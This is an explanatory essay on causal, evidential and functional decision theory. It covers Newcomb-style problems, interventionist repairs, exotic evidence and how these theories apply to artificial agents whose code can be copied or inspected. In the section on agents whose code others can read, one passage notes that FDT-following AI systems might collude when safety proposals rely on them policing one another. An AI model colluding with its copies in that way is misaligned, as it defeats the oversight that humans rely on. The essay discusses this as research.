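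An intervention can be evidence in the same way. In Schwarz's example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two causal models, H1 and H2. Let I be the intervention that makes her perform some act, and O a good outcome that the act does not influence. In H1, I and O each have a chance of 0.9, and in H2 each has a chance of 0.1. They are independent in both models. Her initial credence in O is 0.5. Conditioning on the intervention gives

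C(H1 | I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

C(O | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Her credence in O falls to 0.18 if she conditions on not intervening in this way. If O is worth 100 to her and the act itself lowers her utility by 10, conditioning on the intervention makes the act worth 72 and the alternative 18. She therefore gives up 10 units of utility for good news about something she cannot affect.

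This is a serious problem for Glymour and Meek's claim that an agent who conditions on interventions gets CDT's advice. Their argument relied on the Causal Markov Condition, which applies to the chances within each model. An agent who averages over several models can end up with credences that violate it.

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu have suggested that Schwarz's agent keep a set of probability distributions, one for each model, instead of averaging them into a single credence. Stern accepts that this can be reasonable for someone with no opinion about which model is true. But someone who is 50% confident that a coin is fair and 50% confident that it has two heads can surely have a credence of 0.75 in heads, and Schwarz's agent is in the same position.

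Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposes a better repair, which is to put causal models in the place of Lewis's dependency hypotheses:

U(act) = sum over K of C(K) × V(do(act), K)

Each K is now a causal graph paired with a distribution of objective chances that fits it. The agent calculates the value of the intervention within each model and weights it by the credence she has in that model before acting. In Schwarz's example, O has a probability of 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other, whatever she does, so its average probability is 0.5 for both options. The act is worth 40 and the alternative 50, so she keeps her money.

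The repair also answers Joyce, because a causal model need only include the variables that matter to the decision and any common causes of them. Leaving out a common cause could bring spurious correlations back, and Stern admits that people often can't be sure they have included them all. Another drawback, which Huber notes, is that the theory's advice depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities, whereas Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer for any division. The most serious drawback is that the repair undermines Glymour and Meek's claim that the two camps share a single rule, because the interventionist now weights models by C(K) where an evidentialist would use C(K | act).

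### Whether interventions are redundant

Schwarz noticed that Stern's formula removes unwanted correlations twice, by weighting with C(K) and by replacing the act with do(act). He argued that the weighting was enough. In Newcomb's problem, suppose one causal model gives the million a chance of 1 and the other gives it a chance of 0, which seems natural because the contents of the box are already settled when the agent chooses. Within each model, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, even if she conditions on the act rather than on do(act). The theory could then drop interventions and avoid the worry that a predictable agent has none to make. The result is very close to Lewis's theory, with causal models serving as the dependency hypotheses.

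Schwarz, in *IDT again*, reconsidered after a conversation with Stern. If the million is certain to be in the box, it is certain whatever the predictor forecast, and the arrow from the prediction to the contents makes no difference to any probability. Causal modellers usually rule out such arrows. Under their Minimality Condition, a graph must not contain an arrow that could be deleted without violating the Causal Markov Condition. An orthodox model of Newcomb's problem therefore has to describe how the contents depend on the prediction, and if the agent knows the predictor's success rate, there is only one such model. With a single K, Lewis's weighting makes no difference. Conditioning on the plain act then favours taking one box, as it does under EDT.

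One could keep both models by insisting that the contents still depend on the prediction even when their probability is 1, while denying that the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction. Schwarz doesn't find this entirely unreasonable. But it builds causal relations into the conditional probabilities by stipulation, so it unsurprisingly yields a causal decision theory.

So the redundancy claim fails for orthodox models, but this does little to support Stern's theory. Schwarz points out that a predictable agent can hardly regard her decision as independent of the prediction, so even Stern's formula seems to recommend acting on a correlation. Treating do(x) as an operation on the graph avoids this, but the interventionist must then justify using a graph that she knows is wrong. Lewis has neither difficulty, because his definition allows a dependency hypothesis on which the box is certainly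 full.

### Evidence about the results of a choice

Even an agent who is certain of her causal model and certain that she is intervening can face a different problem if, before she chooses, she has evidence about something that her choice influences. Stern calls such evidence "exotic". Lewis thought cases with this kind of evidence were much harder for decision theory than Newcomb's problem.

In Stern's Birthweight Problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause low birthweight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous. Underweight babies of smokers therefore have better prospects than other underweight babies. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant, and she must decide whether to take it up.

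The graph has this path:

intervention → smoking → birthweight ← genetic condition

Because the oracle has told her about the birthweight, each of its two causes is now evidence about the other. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, that smoking and the condition each guarantee a low birthweight, and that nothing else causes it. If she abstains, only the condition can explain the low weight, so the baby certainly has it. If she intervenes to smoke, smoking explains the low weight, and the probability of the condition is only 10%. Conditioning on the intervention therefore gives her a strong reason to smoke, although smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

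Some exotic evidence doesn't cause this trouble. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes an agent who learns from an oracle that her lungs will blacken, in a world where smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. Given what she knows, smoking doesn't make cancer more likely, and conditioning on the intervention gives that result. Lewis's rule also favours smoking here, while some other versions of CDT count smoking's ordinary effect against it. Stern thinks the agent should smoke. The trouble arises when the effect an agent has learned about has another cause that matters to her, as birthweight does.

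In Stern's first solution, the agent should respond to the oracle's report by calculating as if something outside the graph had fixed the baby's weight, which deletes the arrows into birthweight as well. Smoking is then no evidence about the genes. But the oracle did not tell her that the weight had an outside cause, and she has good reason to think it might result from her own choice. Stern acknowledges that this solution departs from the standard Bayesian practice of conditioning on the content of one's evidence, and that someone could use this to argue against CDT.

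The equal-chances standard for a genuine choice, which Stern explores in *The Chances of Choices*, would deal with both exotic evidence and uncertainty about the model. Under this standard, if an agent has two options, every model she takes seriously must give each intervention a chance of 0.5, so choosing one can't favour any model over another. If we change Schwarz's example so that I has a chance of 0.5 in both models, the agent's credence in H1 given I stays at 0.5, and so does her credence in O. Stern proves the general result that averaging preserves independence between two events if all the distributions agree on the probability of one of them.

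For this purpose the chances need not be equal. The agent only needs to be certain of them, and Stern considers this weaker condition too. It does not help with the oracle, because a pregnant woman may be certain of the chances before and after she hears the news, and her choice will still be evidence about the baby's genes. Requiring equal chances does help. Suppose she starts with a 0.5 chance of intervening to smoke. With the figures above, the news of a low birthweight raises that chance to about 0.91. Her options are no longer equally likely, so by this standard she no longer has a genuine choice, and a theory of genuine choice need not cover her decision.

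The proposal rescues Glymour and Meek's idea that a causal decision theorist can also maximise conditional expected utility. But it requires a standard for genuine choice so demanding that a smoker who is very likely to light up after dinner has no genuine choice about it. For ordinary uncertainty about the model, this is a lot to assume just to avoid changing the weights in a formula, since Stern's 2017 theory gives the causal verdict whatever the chances of the options are. Stern is untroubled that the equal-chances view may be naive. He suggests that if it is false, this may be the beginning of a new argument against CDT's recommendations from within the interventionist approach.

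## The objection from functional decision theory, and the design of artificial agents

Pearl's agent cuts the arrows into her act and leaves the prediction as it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts this surgery but thinks it is done at the wrong node. A good predictor forecasts a choice by running or modelling the reasoning that will produce it. The graph therefore needs a node for the output of that reasoning, with arrows to both the act and the prediction, and the agent should intervene on that node. Yudkowsky first called this timeless decision theory, and he and Nate Soares later developed it into functional decision theory (FDT). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT to academic philosophers.

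### Where to cut the graph

Anna Salamon's 2009 essay *Decision theory* compares three places to cut a causal graph. In Pearl's version, the agent cuts at her act and must treat it as uncorrelated with everything except its effects, so she takes both boxes. She could instead cut at her "innards", the physical circuitry that turns what she perceives into what she does. If the predictor scanned that circuitry, setting it affects both the act and the prediction, so she takes one box. Yudkowsky proposes cutting at the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs, which also leads her to take one box.

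Cutting at the circuitry and cutting at the algorithm lead to different choices when nobody has scanned the agent. Salamon's example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the agent thinks her opponent runs the same algorithm she does. She cooperates if she cuts at the algorithm, because its output determines both moves, but defects if she cuts at her circuitry, because it has no physical effect on her opponent.

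Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules in nearly the same form:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(act = a), x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E(U | …) is expected utility, P is the agent's credences, G is her graph and x is what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the graph that represents her procedure's output on those inputs. She can include this variable without knowing its value, which avoids the apparent circularity.

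In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" makes her take one box and raises the probability of the million to 0.99. Setting it to "both boxes" lowers that probability to 0.01. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box.

In the smoking lesion, however, FDT and Pearl's theory give the same recommendation. The lesion does not compute anyone's decision, so no arrow runs from the decision procedure's output to the lesion or to cancer. The agent's credence in the lesion is the same whichever output she considers, so she smokes.

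If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, however, carriers and non-carriers have different preferences and so run the decision procedure on different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares give each version of the procedure its own node and leave the agent unsure which one controls her. If the lesion has probability p and smoking is worth $1,000 to carriers, the expected value of smoking is higher by p × $1,000, because a carrier's choice takes effect only if the agent is a carrier. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation for them to worry about.

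Their replacement is a case in which the tickle defence does not help. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays, however well she knows her own desires. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying does not remove termites. Yudkowsky and Soares thus agree with Pearl in rejecting acting on mere correlation, but disagree with him about whether an accurate prediction is merely correlated with the act.

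### The boxes are already filled

A causal decision theorist will reply that the agent's reasoning today cannot change what the predictor did last week. The predictor rewards the disposition to take one box, so it may be good to have had that disposition, but the agent is now choosing how many boxes to take.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the dominance argument for two boxes assumes what it needs to prove. In that argument, the agent varies her act while holding the prediction fixed, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator gives 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They also have an argument that does not rely on this comparison. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to take one box, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that would not lower her risk of cancer. So even she treats the two puzzles differently, although Pearl's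 graphs for them have the same shape. The argument is good, but a two-boxer can accept all of it. Binding herself before the prediction would cause the million to be there, but that gives her no reason to leave $1,000 behind once the prediction has been made.

The dispute is sharper when the agent can see the result of the prediction. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in one box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep the money once she is in the city, so the driver sees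 through her promise and leaves her behind. Many people who would take both transparent boxes think she should pay.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill presents a case against FDT. An agent must choose between a left box with a live bomb in it and an empty right box that costs $100. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would choose right, and would have left it out after predicting left. FDT recommends the left box. If the agent's procedure outputs "left", there is almost certainly no bomb, and avoiding the remaining risk is worth less than $100 unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring to take the better one.

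Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their agent will sometimes do badly in the situation she actually faces. They judge a procedure by how its users fare on average, taking into account the situations it leads them into or keeps them out of. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, answers that this is only one way to measure success. Among people who face a full transparent box, those who take both boxes leave richer than those who take one, and the same is true among people who face an empty box.

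Even by the broader standard, FDT does not always win. In Schwarz's example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. Men who follow CDT have much better lives in this situation.

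Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for their theory only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand, and they admit that they have not defined fairness precisely. If Schwarz's case is unfair because the outcome depends on the father's choice, then a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, one of their main examples, is also unfair, because the outcome depends on the copy's choice.

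### If the procedure had a different output

A procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output. An agent whose procedure outputs "one box" must therefore ask what would be in the closed box if a mathematical truth were false. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so on this supposition the box would be both full and empty. He also doubts that the agent's revised credences would still be probabilities, because she would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic that contradicts the supposition.

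Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false, and an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions about who is predicting her. The comparison with mathematicians helps with an agent who has not yet worked out what her procedure will output, but it helps less with their own one-boxer, who is almost certain that she will take one box and must still suppose that she takes both. They concede that their formula needs a graph of logical connections as an input and that nobody knows how to construct one from observation and experiment. Pearl showed how to do this for causal graphs.

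MacAskill questions which arrows belong in such a graph. A predictor may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She does not run or model the agent's procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes, although the case for taking one never appeared to depend on how she predicts. He also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to the people using them. Yudkowsky's graph for Newcomb's problem therefore depends on an interpretation of the predictor, whereas Pearl's depends on physical facts about what influences what.

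Schwarz wonders why the agent should suppose anything impossible. She could suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, follows a similar route and claims to stay within CDT. Wolfgang Spohn had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976. He came to think that the usual graph leaves out the decision itself, meaning the complex of beliefs, desires and intentions that causes the act. If the decision also influences the prediction, the graph is

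prediction ← decision → act

On Spohn's account, an agent's decision to take one box causes both the act and the favourable prediction, by ordinary forward causation. He still advises people to smoke in the standard lesion case, because their decision does not cause cancer. But if the *desire* to smoke caused cancer independently of smoking, he thinks a rational person would have neither the desire nor the habit.

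Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next day that will make them ill for a few hours. A brain scan checks the intention, and the payment does not depend on drinking. On Spohn's account, one should decide before midnight to drink, refuse to reconsider, and drink. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent usually learns about the boxes after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. An agent who discovers an old commitment still has to decide whether to keep it, and by then the predictor has already either put the money in the box or left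 it out.

### Agents whose code others can read

People rarely meet copies of themselves or predictors who can read their minds. Artificial agents may meet both quite often, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out, because others can duplicate or inspect their code. A mechanised causal graph gives every ordinary variable an extra parent, which represents the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does for each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem the connections are

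act ← decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction

The rule replaces the disposition in the earlier graph, so the results of conditioning on the act and of intervening on it are unchanged. If the agent intervenes on the rule instead, she changes both the act and the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to show that FDT departs from Pearl in two separate ways. First, the agent chooses a rule without conditioning on what she has observed, which they call being "updateless". Second, she uses a graph with logical connections, in which changing her rule also changes the rule of anyone running the same code. An updateless version of CDT departs from Pearl only in the first way.

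| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act and observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act, condition on observations | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

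With a 99% accurate predictor, agents following CDT or EDT average $11,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, while an agent whose rule is to leave the $1,000 whenever she sees the million averages $990,010. She can get the larger sum without any view about what would follow from false mathematics. Only cooperation with a copy requires the logical graph, because physically changing one agent's rule does not change the copy's.

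This matters to a designer who has to obtain the graph. In principle, the designer can learn what CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the designer would randomly assign decision rules instead. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would reveal what FDT needs, and they call this FDT's "epistemic problem".

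Unlike the agent, a designer who installs a decision rule before anyone inspects the code intervenes on the rule itself, and the prediction is one of the effects. Under Pearl's own theory, she should therefore build a machine that takes one box. Schwarz, asked to design a successful agent for the real world, would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would cooperate with its copy for the copy's sake but still take both boxes, which he considers harmless because such predictors hardly ever arise. It is less clear that they are so rare for software. Cooperation between copies is not always welcome either. MacDermott and colleagues note that some safety proposals rely on AI systems policing one another, and systems that follow FDT might collude instead.

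### Choices in sequence

Most artificial agents make many choices and observe the results as they go. Everitt and colleagues found that EDT splits into two theories in this setting. An agent can treat as evidence either her next act alone or her whole plan, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. Suppose she might have a parasite that makes people fond of cats, and a doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee. If she knows that she would not pet a kitten and treats her whole plan as evidence, she concludes that she is probably healthy and skips the doctor, whereas if she considers only her next act, she goes to the doctor.

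CDT does not split. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the planned acts gives the same beliefs about the next observation as intervening on the next act alone, because an intervention is never evidence about the hidden state. This is consistent with the one-boxing version of CDT in the table, because that version intervenes on the rule that a predictor might have read, while Everitt and colleagues intervene on the acts that a plan prescribes, one after another. A longer plan does not make CDT one-box if the interventions are still on the acts.

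In another of their examples, an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has not yet made the forecast, then takes one box and ends up with about $700,000. An EDT agent takes one box without the contract and saves the fee, but she would avoid looking inside the closed box even if looking were free, because she would take both boxes once she had seen the contents.

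### What an intended choice reveals

Pearl's own work on learning agents starts from the opposite problem, that an intervention can discard useful information. In his example, 200 students choose between two schools, 100 going to each, and all of them fail the state exam. Another 200 are randomly assigned to the same schools, and half of those at each school pass. One explanation is that each school neglects a subject that the exam requires, and students who choose for themselves pick the school that neglects their weak subject.

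The observed results favour neither school, since everyone who chose failed. The interventions do not help either, with a pass rate of 0.5 for both. Together, however, they settle the matter. Half of those assigned to school B would have chosen it anyway, and they fail. So

P(pass | do(B)) = 0.5 × P(pass | do(B), inclined to A) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

and the missing probability must be 1. A student inclined to A should go to B, and by the same reasoning a student inclined to B should go to A. Students who know this may worry that changing their minds puts them among those who choose B, who also fail. Pearl replies that the students in the study chose without seeing the results, so the figures do not cover someone who has second thoughts because of them. He advises switching once.

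Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, applied this idea to a standard learning problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and tries to find the one that pays best. A hidden factor, such as a gambler's drunkenness, may influence both which machine she reaches for and what it pays. Their agent notices which machine it is about to play, conditions on that intention, then compares what each machine would pay if the agent intervened to play it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) proves that the best ordinary intervention never does better than the best strategy in a larger set that includes strategies of this kind, although an agent with more strategies also has more to explore. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions.

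How much this method helps a machine depends on whether the machine's choices have hidden causes. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) objects that a program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a learner with access to the program can usually see what causes the program's choices. The method looks more useful for a program that advises students or gamblers, because it cannot observe their reasons.

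Conditioning on an intention does not lead to one-boxing. If Newcomb's agent notices that she is about to take one box, her credence in the million may rise to 0.99. But the surgery is still at the act, so taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more, and she takes both.

### Learning to play Newcomb's problem

An agent that learns by trial and error can also learn to two-box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues about agents that learn a value for each action. When the environment responds to an agent's policy, such agents can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, meaning those that are still best given the predictions they lead to. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because a predictor who reads a one-boxing policy fills the closed box, and an agent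 that occasionally tries both boxes then finds that this pays $1,000 more. If the predictor could also foresee each of these trials, the agent would find the closed box empty and learn that taking both boxes pays less.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies and picks the one with the best worst-case result. Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the closed one. If the predictor's accuracy is r, always taking one box pays 10r on average and always taking both pays 11 − 10r, so one box is better when r exceeds 0.55. The agent switched to one box at that point. But it had nothing to learn, because the programmers gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a model in which the prediction depends on its policy. An agent that maximised ordinary expected value over policies in that model would also have taken one box.
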